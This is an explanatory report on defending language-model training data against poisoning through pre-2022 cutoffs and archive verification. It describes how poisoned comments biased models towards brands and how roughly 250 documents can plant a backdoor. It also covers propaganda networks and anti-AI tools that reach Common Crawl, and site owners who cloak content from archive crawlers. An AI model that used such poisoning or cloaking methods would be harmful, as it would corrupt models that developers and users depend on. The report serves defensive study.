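To test whether comments could change a model, the same researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked which of two sentences, identical except for the brand they praised, the model assigned a higher probability. The scores below are for the largest model.

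| Share of poison in pretraining | Prefers the attacker's brand, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even at the lowest dose, the effect is clear before fine-tuning, but it nearly vanishes afterwards. Each score averages 60 test comparisons, 20 for each of three pairs of brands, so a gap of two or three percentage points amounts to one or two comparisons. Smaller models kept more of the bias. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

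This result doesn't fully agree with the other experiments. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that product preferences survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found that larger agents were easier to poison. The studies used different poison, fine-tuning data and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement. A developer shouldn't count on fine-tuning to remove poison, or assume that everything planted in the pretraining data will reach users.

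Even the lowest dose, 0.001%, is more than 250 comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to target nearly 8 million pages to get that many comments into the training data.

### Whether a small slice of recent data is safe

A developer might keep an early cutoff for nearly all the data and add a small set of recent pages so that the model knows about recent events. None of the experiments tested this arrangement, so the calculations here are inferences from the published figures.

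If the developer adds a random 10% of the pages in a recent crawl, each planted document's inclusion probability falls from 0.13% to 0.013%. An attacker who needs 250 documents must then try about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. An attacker who had planted just enough for the full crawl would get about 25 documents into the sample, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

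Mixing the slice with nine times as much text from before the cutoff reduces the poison's share to a tenth of what it was, but the number of poisoned documents stays the same. If a simple backdoor depends on that number rather than the share, mixing does little to prevent it.

| What the developer does with the recent crawl | Poisoned documents from 190,000 attempts | Attempts needed for 250 documents |
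|---|---|---|
| Uses all of it | 250 | 190,000 |
| Uses all of it, mixed with nine times as much old data | 250 | 190,000 |
| Uses a random 10% | 25 | 1.9 million |
| Uses a random 10%, mixed with nine times as much old data | 25 | 1.9 million |

The case for ignoring dilution is strong for simple triggers but weaker in other cases. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 50,000 poisoned documents led the 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce the malicious command on 20.8% of prompts, but the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on two and a half times as much text, did so on only 0.8%. Dilution could explain the difference, but so could chance, since each figure comes from one run.

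Dilution does help against a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted training data rose. The damage grew in proportion to that share raised to a fixed exponent (a power law). A developer worried about junk in recent crawls can therefore reduce the damage by adding clean old text, though this may do little about a backdoor.

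Sampling has limits too. It forces an attacker to plant ten times as much text, which may not stop someone who posts automatically. The sample also has to be random, because a developer who picks the recent pages that look most useful, perhaps news sites and software documentation, is much more likely to include text that an attacker has planted on exactly those pages. And if the developer repeats the sample several times during training to help the model learn the new facts, the model also sees each poisoned document several times, which could undo some of the protection.

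### Who is planting text, and how far it has got

The remaining quantity to estimate is the number of poisoning attempts. Three claims are easily confused: that people are trying to influence models, that their text has entered training data, and that it has changed a model's behaviour.

There is good evidence that people are trying to poison web data. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The Russian news outlet Meduza (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, thought the network's main aim was probably to manipulate AI systems rather than to reach human readers.

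Opponents of AI have also built tools to interfere with training. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied these by searching Reddit posts and following up the tools that people mentioned. A program called Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Poison Fountain, the source of the faulty documentation that the team ran through the three pipelines, also supplies code with errors in it. Website owners can serve its output to visiting crawlers. Only 151 of the 3,312 anti-AI actions that the team found in Reddit posts involved data poisoning.

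| Source | Attempt | Inclusion | Effect through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Over 3.6 million articles in 2024 | Present in Common Crawl | Unproven |
| Nepenthes | Public since January 2025 | 495 distinct documents in Common Crawl, January to June 2026; one page found in a released training set | Untested |
| Poison Fountain | Public since December 2025 | 14 documents in Common Crawl over the same six months | Untested |

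The training set in the table is FineWeb, which Hugging Face builds from Common Crawl. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched FineWeb's versions of two 2025 crawls, which total more than 443 million documents, for pages from one Nepenthes maze. Common Crawl had captured 36 of the maze's pages in those crawls, and one of them was in FineWeb. The team expected about that many, because their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters let through 3.0% of such pages.

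One page in 443 million is tiny, but it understates the total because the team looked only for pages from a single known maze. The finding still shows that a released training set can contain text from a tool built to obstruct crawlers. Poisoned code may get through more easily. In the team's test of a published pipeline for code, 93.6% of Poison Fountain's samples passed, almost the same share as for real code, though about two thirds of the code samples they checked by hand had defects. The test assumes that somebody first uploads the code to a public repository.

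*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, found articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl. It also reports signs that models had absorbed some of them, though DFRLab calls this early evidence. The articles may also have spread through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages often cite the network and that links to it on Wikipedia and X had grown exponentially since February 2022.

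Evidence of an effect on models is much weaker. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found in 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. But many chatbots search the web while answering, and a chatbot can repeat an article that its model never saw in training. NewsGuard's own account, as quoted by Meduza, is about the data that chatbots retrieve. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) audited chatbots and concluded that references to the network "reflect information gaps, not manipulation" (the wording is from the audit's title, as given in its appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*). On this view, chatbots cite the network when few better sources cover a question. The audit was narrow and preliminary, so it isn't conclusive. If live search is the main cause, a training cutoff won't help, because the chatbot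 will still find today's articles.

The risk of a backdoor depends on the largest set of documents that pushes a model towards the same behaviour, so adding up all this material would give a misleading estimate. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from the tools that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced, including 55 from a maze that a blogger had built. The total is more than twice 250, but the documents don't teach a model to respond to one shared trigger, so there is no reason to expect a backdoor from them.

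By that measure, someone who owns many websites is more worrying than someone who posts comments. The Pravda network, for example, can publish without anyone's permission. If crawlers captured one in a hundred of its 2024 articles, and filters kept one in twenty of those, about 1,800 would reach a training set. Both rates are guesses, and news articles without a trigger would not create a backdoor. But the network could probably exceed the threshold for a simple trigger if its owners wanted to, though it might fall well short of the hundreds of thousands of documents behind Hu and colleagues' strongest results.

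How much the risk has grown each year is harder to estimate. The tools in the table appeared in 2025, and the number of Pravda links had been growing since 2022, so deliberate contamination has very likely increased. But researchers began looking for it only recently, mostly in crawls from 2025 and 2026. They have found little in older crawls partly because they have hardly searched them, and a quiet, targeted campaign from 2021 might have left no public announcement to prompt a search.

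## Proving that archived content is as old as it claims to be

A capture date does not protect training data if someone later altered the stored copy. A developer with a cutoff of 1 January 2022 therefore needs reason to believe that the files they hold in 2026 match those the archive wrote in 2021.

A developer can check an archive in five steps:

1. Obtain the raw stored files, usually WARC files, instead of pages as the archive's website displays them.
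2. Compute a cryptographic hash of each file and compare it with the one the archive published.
3. Look for proof from outside the archive that the published hash existed before the cutoff.
4. Compare a sample of pages with copies that another organisation made or stored separately.
5. Record whatever is missing, altered or unproven.

The third step is the hardest because very few people were collecting that kind of proof for web archives in 2021. How far a developer can get with the other steps depends on the archive.

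### Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and Wikipedia dumps

| | Common Crawl | Internet Archive (Wayback Machine) | Wikipedia dumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture method | Its own crawler saves each server's raw response | Several crawlers, plus pages that users ask it to save | Export from Wikipedia's own database |
| Hashes | One for each page's raw content, in the index | One for each capture, and one for each WARC file | One for each file |
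| Later deletions | Published files stay; removed addresses disappear from the index | Captures can disappear from public view | Wikimedia deletes old dumps after about six months |
| Coverage | About two billion pages per crawl | Over a trillion pages since 1996 | The whole encyclopedia |
| Bulk access | Anyone can download the files | Mostly page by page; few raw files are public | Anyone can download current dumps; older ones only from other people's copies |

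Common Crawl is the easiest archive to check, because a developer can download the original files. Their names include capture times. One file covers captures from 08:14 to 10:14 on 20 April 2018, and the storage system lists it as last written at 10:27. These times are consistent, but they all come from Common Crawl's own storage, so they aren't independent evidence of the file's age.

A dispute with publishers has drawn attention to how little Common Crawl's archive files change. Common Crawl agreed to remove articles by *The New York Times* and a group of Danish publishers, but *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that they were still there, according to Press Gazette. Common Crawl replied that it can't edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* explains that Common Crawl instead leaves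 the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public indexes. The same article reports, citing storage logs, that no content file has changed since 2016.

That is bad for the publishers but helps a developer who wants unaltered files. It also means that a page can still be in the archive when its address is missing from the index. Common Crawl will have to rewrite the files if a court ever forces it to delete pages, and the new files won't match the old hashes. Developers would then need a list of the deletions to tell them apart from tampering.

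More publishers now block Common Crawl. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website states what crawlers may fetch. Common Crawl's published registry of sites that have opted out includes the Associated Press, the BBC and hundreds of domains from one trade group, according to Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that another trade group, DCN, sent a cease-and-desist letter on 3 June 2026 on behalf of six large newsrooms. These blocks mainly affect new crawls, so a 2021 crawl may well contain news sites that a 2026 crawl lacks.

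The Internet Archive goes back much further and often has many captures of the same address. In *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) sampled 27.3 million addresses with 3.8 billion captures from 1996 to 2021. That averages about 140 captures per address, although popular pages probably account for a large share. A developer can often compare captures to narrow down when a page changed.

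The Internet Archive publishes hashes of its WARC files, but the public generally can't download the files, as Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*. Someone who wants a few thousand pages can request most of them in raw form, one at a time, but this is too slow for a training corpus.

Wikipedia dumps come from the encyclopedia's database, so there is no crawler for a page's owner to deceive. Old dumps are hard to find, though, because Wikimedia will have deleted them. A developer who can't find one from 2021 can rebuild the text as it stood at the end of that year from Wikimedia's full edit history, which dates every version of every article. Editors can't backdate their edits because Wikipedia's servers set the time. The rebuilt text is still weaker evidence than a dump that somebody stored in 2021, because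 it depends on the database having stayed intact since then. It will also lack articles that administrators have deleted.

### Changing what an old snapshot displays

When someone opens a page in the Wayback Machine, their browser assembles it from many stored pieces and runs the original page's scripts. Outsiders can interfere with this process. In *Rewriting History*, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017) found a 2011 snapshot of reuters.com that relied on a domain nobody owned anymore. Without breaking into the archive's servers, they bought the domain and used it to replace text and images for everyone who viewed the snapshot, then switched the attack off.

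The Internet Archive responded by telling browsers not to load material from outside the archive when they display a snapshot. It also began showing the capture date of each piece of a page, so users could spot pieces much newer than the rest.

These measures didn't stop an attacker who prepares a page before the archive saves it. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, built their own websites and asked eight archives to save pages from them. In seven of the eight, including the Wayback Machine, they could change how a snapshot displayed long after its capture. They got around the Wayback Machine's rule against outside material because it didn't cover all of the archive's own pages. The exception was Archive.today, which keeps a static copy and removes the scripts. Megalodon, a Japanese archive, tightened its security during the study, but the attack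 still worked in one viewing mode.

Training on raw files avoids all of this, provided that the developer's software reads the stored text without running the page's scripts. Discussing the earlier attacks, the blog post *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017) similarly argued that an archive can fix how it displays a page but can't repair lost or damaged content, and that anyone with a critical use for an archived page should therefore rely on the stored data.

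### Deceiving the crawler

Kirchner and colleagues' second finding, which matters more for training, is that a page's owner could show false content to all eight archives at the moment of capture while ordinary visitors saw the real page. The owner only has to recognise the archive's crawler.

The team tested how easily a website can recognise an archive's crawlers by having each archive save at least 195 pages and recording the internet addresses that fetched them. The Wayback Machine's crawlers used 19 addresses, all in a network registered under the Internet Archive's name, and all 19 had appeared after 21 saved pages. Three archives used a single address each. Archive.today was the hardest to recognise, with 47 addresses across 27 networks and new ones still appearing when the study ended.

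False content of this kind goes directly into the raw file. The file has a genuine capture date and a correct hash, and nothing in it shows that other visitors saw something else.

The study didn't include Common Crawl, but recognising its crawler takes no research. Common Crawl says the crawler identifies itself as "CCBot" on every visit, which is good practice because it lets website owners turn it away. It also means that any owner could have served CCBot a poisoned page that no human reader would see or report.

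An archived page can differ from what people read even if the site sends every visitor the same file. Common Crawl stores pages before any scripts run, and scripts often replace part of the text in the visitor's browser.

The team told the archives about the problems in April 2025. Within three weeks, Perma.cc, a service run by Harvard's law library, had patched the flaw that let owners change old snapshots. Perma.cc called deception at capture "hard to avoid". The Internet Archive and Archive.today had acknowledged the findings and were still in contact with the team when the paper came out that October. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that archives spread their crawlers over many networks to make them harder to recognise.

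A cutoff at least limits the problem to site owners who were deceiving crawlers before the cutoff date. To catch them, a developer can compare Common Crawl's copy of a page with one from an archive that uses different crawlers. The comparison will miss any owner who deceived both, and it will flag many legitimate pages that show different text to different visitors. It is probably worth doing only for very important pages, such as the documentation of widely used software.

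### How a hash can establish a date

*Challenges in Timestamping Archived Web Pages* (Aturban, Nelson and Weigle, 2017) illustrates the basic problem with an archived page about carbon dioxide. The page gave a concentration of 406.31 parts per million in August 2017, but the same archived page gave 270.31 in October. A reader who sees only the second version cannot tell that anything is wrong.

A hash can prove a file's age if somebody recorded it early enough. Suppose an archive stores a software installation page in 2021, computes its hash and publishes the hash where the archive can't change it later. In 2026 a developer computes the hash of their own copy. If the two hashes match, the copy is the 2021 file, because nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same hash.

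Now suppose nobody computed a hash in 2021, and in 2024 someone with access to the file inserted a malicious package name. A hash first computed in 2026 would be a hash of the altered file. The developer's copy would match it, but the match would not show that the file is unchanged since 2021.

| Earliest outside record of the hash | What a match in 2026 proves | Does the file meet a cutoff of 1 January 2022? |
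|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The file has not changed since November 2021 | Yes |
| June 2023 | The file has not changed since June 2023 | Unproven; someone could have altered it before then |
| December 2026 | The file existed in December 2026 | Unproven |

A hash recorded at a certain time proves only that the file existed by then. The file could be much older, and its contents could be false. That proof is enough for a cutoff, which only requires the content to be old enough.

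The record of a file's hash has to be outside the archive's control, because an intruder who can rewrite the archive's files can often rewrite its list of hashes too. A trusted timestamp is independent proof that a file with a given hash existed by a given time. The simplest kind comes from a company that adds the time to the hash and signs both. Anyone relying on it has to trust the company's clock and trust that nobody has stolen its signing key.

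Another way is to put the hash into a public record that many people copy. Bitcoin's blockchain, the shared ledger behind the cryptocurrency, is a common choice. Each block of entries contains the hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry means redoing the large amount of computation behind every later block.

Recording billions of hashes one by one would be expensive, so timestamping services combine them in a Merkle tree. With four files, it works like this:

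1. Compute the hashes of the files: A, B, C and D.
2. Hash A and B together to get E, and hash C and D together to get F.
3. Hash E and F together to get a single value, the root, and publish it.
4. To prove later that the first file was in the tree, supply B and F. Anyone can hash the file to get A, combine A with B to get E, combine E with F, and check that the result is the published root.

The proof's size grows very slowly with the number of files. *Timestamping through the Singularity* mentions a timestamping service with 90,000 hashes waiting. Proving that any one file belongs to a tree that size takes only 17 neighbouring hashes, or about half a kilobyte.

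A public append-only log applies the same idea to a list that keeps growing. The operator adds new hashes at the end and regularly publishes a signed root. For any two roots, the operator can supply a short proof that the later list contains the entire earlier list, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator alters an old entry, no such proof exists, and anyone who kept an old root can expose the change. Web browsers already rely on logs like this, called Certificate Transparency logs, to catch falsely issued website certificates. Carlini and colleagues suggested something similar for training datasets, partly to prevent a hacked publisher from giving different users different versions unnoticed.

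Older archives' indexes mostly use the hash function SHA-1. *Unique Key for Web Captures* points out that people can now deliberately create two files with the same SHA-1 hash. To exploit this, an attacker would have to prepare both files before the capture and then gain access to the storage to swap them. Making a new file match the SHA-1 hash of an ordinary existing page is still impractical. An old SHA-1 record is therefore good evidence in most cases, but a developer should add a stronger hash, such as SHA-256, for future use.

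### The timestamps that exist

In 2017, Bitcoin developer Peter Todd made the largest attempt to timestamp an archive. He combined the hashes of 750 million files at the Internet Archive in one Merkle tree and put the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Digital Journal's *Internet Archive 'carbon dated' using Bitcoin technology* reports that the files were books, films, recordings, documents and software, and that the work had not yet covered the Wayback Machine's web pages. The title of Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* therefore overstates the result.

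Little seems to have happened since. When Mastodon user verpcr asked about the project, Todd replied that there had been no progress and that it needed the Internet Archive's cooperation to work best. verpcr also noted that the web page with the old timestamps had been down for more than five years. The root is still in the blockchain, but people can't use it to check a file without that file's neighbouring hashes.

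Common Crawl (2025) has described a plan to record its checksums on a blockchain with the company Constellation Network. This would help developers who want a cutoff of 2025 or later, but it comes too late for a crawl from 2021.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to timestamping an archive. *Time stamping*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the hashes and proofs for 780 billion archived items would take up about 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few hundred dollars' worth of hard drives. It estimates that the whole project would cost a five-figure sum per year. Commenters thought that was too low. One pointed out that computing the hashes would require reading more than 100 petabytes of content, and another that the work would need at least one full-time engineer, at $130,000 to $250,000 a year. The Internet Archive could avoid most of the reading by timestamping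 the SHA-1 hashes it already has. Even the higher estimates are small compared with the cost of training a large model. One commenter suggested that AI developers could use the timestamps to train on data from before AI-generated text became common.

For 2021, developers mostly have to look for proof left by accident. A research group may have published a dataset in early 2022 with the hashes of the pages it used, or a university may have kept a copy of Common Crawl's index. The Wayback Machine may also hold a 2021 capture of the page where Wikimedia listed the hashes of that month's dump. An attacker would have to alter the records of both organisations to forge that evidence. Aturban and colleagues describe an earlier project in which they created such evidence deliberately, by publishing lists of hashes and having several archives capture them.

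If nothing turns up, the developer has to decide whether to trust the archive's dates. That seems reasonable for Common Crawl files that come directly from its own storage, because an attacker would have needed write access to that storage to change them, and anyone who had kept an older copy could have noticed the change. There is much less reason to trust a repackaged copy from a third party. In either case, if the developer timestamps the files now, nobody can alter them undetected between 2026 and the next training run.

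Government agencies give similar advice about data that developers already hold. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends hashes to check data in storage and in transit, digital signatures to authenticate changes, and a signed, append-only record of where data came from. For datasets that consist of web addresses, it recommends that publishers attach hashes and that users check them when downloading the content.

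### Why the same archived page gives different hashes

A developer without access to raw files might try to hash pages as the archive displays them. Aturban and colleagues tested whether this works by downloading 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives 39 times each between November 2017 and January 2019. They computed a combined hash of each page and everything it loaded, such as images and style sheets. They left out the parts they expected to change, such as the banners that archives add.

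An archived page should never change, so all 39 hashes of each page should have been the same. That was true of only 11.55% of the pages. The other 88.45% produced at least two different hashes, and 16% produced a new hash with every download. About 40% had already changed by the second download, a day or two after the first.

Most of the causes Aturban and colleagues describe were harmless. One archived government page had a script that picked one of three header pictures at random. Some archives filled in missing images after someone viewed a page, upgraded their display software or moved a collection to a new address. Perma.cc used an outside service that disguised email addresses to prevent spam, and this altered even the supposedly raw versions of its pages.

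With this many false alarms, a changed hash is almost useless as a sign of tampering. Hashing works well on stored files because they don't pass through display software. Even then, two archives can have different hashes for the same text if one received the server's response compressed and the other didn't. A mismatch between archives is a reason to decompress both copies and compare the text, but it doesn't by itself show that anybody altered either one.

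If the Wayback Machine can't supply a requested capture, it silently returns the nearest one in time. Aturban and colleagues requested a page from August 2008 twice, six weeks apart, and the second time they received a capture from 2009 with different content. A request for a page from December 2021 could likewise return one from March 2022, so a program that collects pages from the Wayback Machine has to check the date of each capture it receives and discard any made after the cutoff.

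### The cost of insisting on an exact match

A developer who has the old hashes but not the old files can lose a lot of data by requiring exact matches, as the recheck of CC-3M by Carlini and colleagues shows.

| CC-3M images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| On the original list | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still identical to the original file | 1.1 million | 33% |

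A developer who accepted only exact matches would lose two thirds of the dataset. Of the 2.2 million lost images, 1.8 million were still online but had changed. Most of those changes were probably harmless resizing or recompression, but the developer can't use a hash to distinguish them from malicious changes.

One compromise is a perceptual hash, which gives similar images the same or nearly the same value. It would recover many of the resized pictures, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

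Similarity is an even worse test for text. If someone changes one package name in a 500-word installation guide, 99.8% of the words stay the same. Any measure loose enough to ignore a new date in the page's footer would probably ignore the new package name too. Similarity scores can still help with sorting by picking out pages that have changed beyond recognition, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether a page counts as old.

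A developer who has the stored files avoids almost all of this burden, because an unaltered file will match its hash however old it is.

### Comparing copies and recording gaps

A second copy can help settle whether archived content was altered. In 2018, the television host Joy-Ann Reid said that someone had fabricated old posts on her blog, in the archived copies of it, or both. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering with its copies. Reporters then found the disputed posts in the Library of Congress's web archive and in Archive.today, according to a later comment under *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine*, so an intruder would have had to alter the copies in all three archives.

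Matching copies are stronger evidence when the archives have less in common. The Library of Congress used the same capture technology as the Internet Archive but stored its pages separately, so its copy was good evidence against tampering in storage and weaker evidence against capture errors. If somebody had altered the live blog before any of the three archives captured it, all of them would have saved the altered text.

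During the dispute, someone added a robots.txt request to the live blog, and the Wayback Machine automatically hid all its old captures of the site. Whoever controls a domain today could therefore hide captures from years earlier, including those of pages published by a previous owner. A developer who finds no capture of a page from 2021 can't conclude that the page didn't exist then.

Some gaps come from ordinary faults. Common Crawl keeps a public list of known errors for each crawl. The August 2018 WARC files, for example, contain an extra blank line in each stored response, and an index from 2015 lacks the field that shows whether the crawler fetched a page successfully. A developer who corrects such errors should also keep the original files, because the corrected versions won't match the published hashes.

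For each file, the developer's record should include the source, the hash, the capture dates and the earliest date for which outside proof exists. It should also list missing files, known faults and addresses that the archive has since hidden. The developer can then apply the cutoff in two ways. Under a strict rule, the developer uses the date of the outside proof, so a 2021 file whose hash first appears elsewhere in 2023 counts as 2023 data. Under a looser rule, the developer accepts the archive's own capture date if the file came directly from the archive and matches its published hash. The strict rule would currently exclude most web pages archived in 2021, so many developers will probably have to use the looser rule for all but their most sensitive data.

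## Measuring what is lost by leaving out recent data

In December 2026, a developer who trains only on copies archived before 1 January 2022 gives up almost five years of the web. The model lacks information about recent events, software and language, and it may also do slightly worse at tasks that don't require recent information. These losses grow at different speeds, so a developer has to measure them separately.

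### Training models that differ only in their dates

The cleanest way to measure what is lost is to train several models that differ only in when their data ends, then give them all the same tests. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DatedGPT* for research on financial forecasting. They trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. They took the text from FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, and sorted it by the year Common Crawl captured it. Each round of training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so a large developer could easily repeat the experiment on its own data.

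Changing the data filter along with the cutoff date can spoil the comparison. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compares two models of 1.71 billion parameters, one trained on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational content. The filter raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. That is a larger gain than Yan and colleagues' models got from eleven years of newer data, so a developer who changes the filter and the date together will mostly measure the effect of the filter.

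A filter can also bring later knowledge into older data. FineWeb-Edu's filter learned from ratings that Llama 3, a 2024 model, gave to pages from a 2024 crawl, so even Yan and colleagues' 2013 model trained on pages that a much newer model had helped to choose. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to keep models up to date, left out a similar filter for this reason.

Fine-tuning raises the same problem, because examples written today can teach an old model new facts. For each year, Yan and colleagues made about 60,000 questions and answers from that year's web pages. A 2026 model wrote them but was allowed to use only words from the source page and a fixed list of connecting words, and a program rejected any example that broke this rule.

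The amount of training text should also be the same for every cutoff date. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in date order and released a copy for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The later copies seem to have been trained on more text as well as newer text, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference between copies comes from the newer text.

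Holding the amount of text fixed hides the drawback that an earlier cutoff leaves less to choose from. This doesn't matter to a developer who needs 100 billion tokens, but it could to one who needs 20 trillion. Overlap between crawls makes the shortage less severe. When the FineWeb team kept only one document for each web address across 96 crawls, 20 trillion tokens shrank to 5.6 trillion.

Finally, the tests should include questions without dates as well as questions with them, because some years' crawls can cover even old knowledge better than others. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used eight yearly versions of Kelly and colleagues' model to find which questions in six standard tests depend on the crawl year. The most variable group included a question about when a meteoroid becomes a meteorite, and the answer to that has not changed in decades.

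### General ability

Models trained on newer crawls seem to perform better, but the difference is small. The table shows some of Yan and colleagues' results before fine-tuning, as percentages of correct answers. The averages are simple means of the four tests.

| Data ends | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | PIQA (practical know-how) | Average |
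|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 67.2 | 34.6 | 48.8 | 69.8 | 55.1 |
| 2017 | 69.3 | 39.3 | 51.3 | 71.1 | 57.8 |
| 2021 | 68.6 | 38.4 | 52.3 | 70.5 | 57.5 |
| 2024 | 71.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 71.3 | 59.4 |

Eleven years of newer data raised the average by about four points. Nearly all of that gain came before 2017 and after 2022, with no overall gain in between. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the average sometimes moved by a point from one year to the next, as when it fell between 2018 and 2019. The two-point difference between 2021 and 2024 is therefore probably real, but its size is imprecise. All twelve models scored about 25% on MMLU, a harder academic test, which is no better than guessing, so models this small can't show whether the date of the data matters for more difficult knowledge.

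Li and colleagues found a similarly small effect. A 3-billion-parameter model they trained on the May 2013 crawl alone averaged 48.5 on 22 general tasks, and a model trained on crawls up to July 2024 averaged 50.6. The second model was trained on twice as much text, which may account for part of the gain.

The most detailed comparison of individual crawls is in Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an article about how the company built the FineWeb dataset. The team trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 crawls, using 27 billion tokens per model. Some crawls produced much worse models than others, and the most recent few did well. The team looked for an explanation in the most common web addresses and in leaked test questions, but found nothing conclusive.

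Leaked questions are an obvious possible cause, since a crawl from 2024 can contain tests published in 2018. Su and colleagues searched 55 billion tokens of the data used to train Kelly and colleagues' models and found matches for only 2% to 3% of the test questions in the groups they compared. Most of the matches came from pages that the test writers had used as sources, such as WikiHow articles. The yearly models' scores on a test also did not jump after its release. This is decent evidence that leaks are not the main cause, although the team searched only a small sample of each year's text.

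Kelly and colleagues' model with data up to December 2024 averaged 58.1% on seven tests, compared with 69.2% for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size with no date restriction. The first model's data was recent enough that a lack of recent text can't explain the 11-point gap. The gap more likely comes from how much text the two models were trained on and how their developers trained them. Kelly and colleagues also attribute most of it to scale.

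A 2022 cutoff lowers scores on easy tests of general ability by perhaps two points, and better filtering might recover them. This estimate comes entirely from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### Facts and language

The loss is clearer in tests that use material from known years. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on text scraped up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, with training and test examples sorted by year.

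On average, a model lost 0.41 points for every year between its pretraining data and the test. The loss was larger on the two news tasks, at 0.59 and 0.73 points a year. Fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not remove this loss, so a developer can't count on recent fine-tuning data to make up for old pretraining data.

Performance fell more steeply when the test data was newer than the pretraining data than when it was older. A cutoff creates the first situation, so 0.41 points probably underestimates the loss it would cause. The effect may also be larger in bigger models. Longpre and colleagues found no significant effect in models of 20 million parameters, but they tested only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

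Training on newer data can also make a model worse at predicting older text. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, trained very small models on crawls from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on news from 2011. The later the crawl, the worse the model predicted the old news.

Li and colleagues' results show how much the loss from leaving out recent data depends on the subject. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch seven times, each time on all the crawls up to a different date between 2013 and 2024, and measured each version's perplexity on text from its own time and from later. The table gives the older models' excess perplexity over a model trained on data up to July 2024, converted from the logarithms the team reported. A negative number means the older models did better.

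| Text | Excess perplexity on text from the model's own time | Excess perplexity on later text |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 4% | 18% |
| News sites | 2% | 11% |
| Names in Wikipedia passages that changed | 4% | 8% |
| Names in Wikipedia passages that did not change | 3% | 6% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 6% | 16% |
| PyTorch documentation | 6% | 22% |
| NumPy documentation | 1% | 2% |
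| Mathematics questions | −3% | −2% |

The tests cover different periods, so the order of the rows is only approximate, but the two ends of the range are far apart. Documentation for PyTorch, a neural network library released in 2016, becomes much harder to predict. Mathematics doesn't become any harder, and crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for it.

In the two Wikipedia rows, the rise in difficulty for unchanged passages is more than half as large as the rise for changed ones. New facts can't explain the rise for unchanged passages, so part of the apparent loss of facts must have some other cause, perhaps how often the rest of the web mentions the same names.

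A cutoff also weakens a model's knowledge of the years just before it, because people keep writing about events long after they happen. When Li and colleagues trained a model month by month, it often did best on a given month's Wikipedia content after training on several more years of data. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found the same delay in the much larger Llama 2 (70 billion parameters). They asked it questions whose answers had changed at least four times since 2000, such as who holds a certain title. Its training data ran to September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 best.

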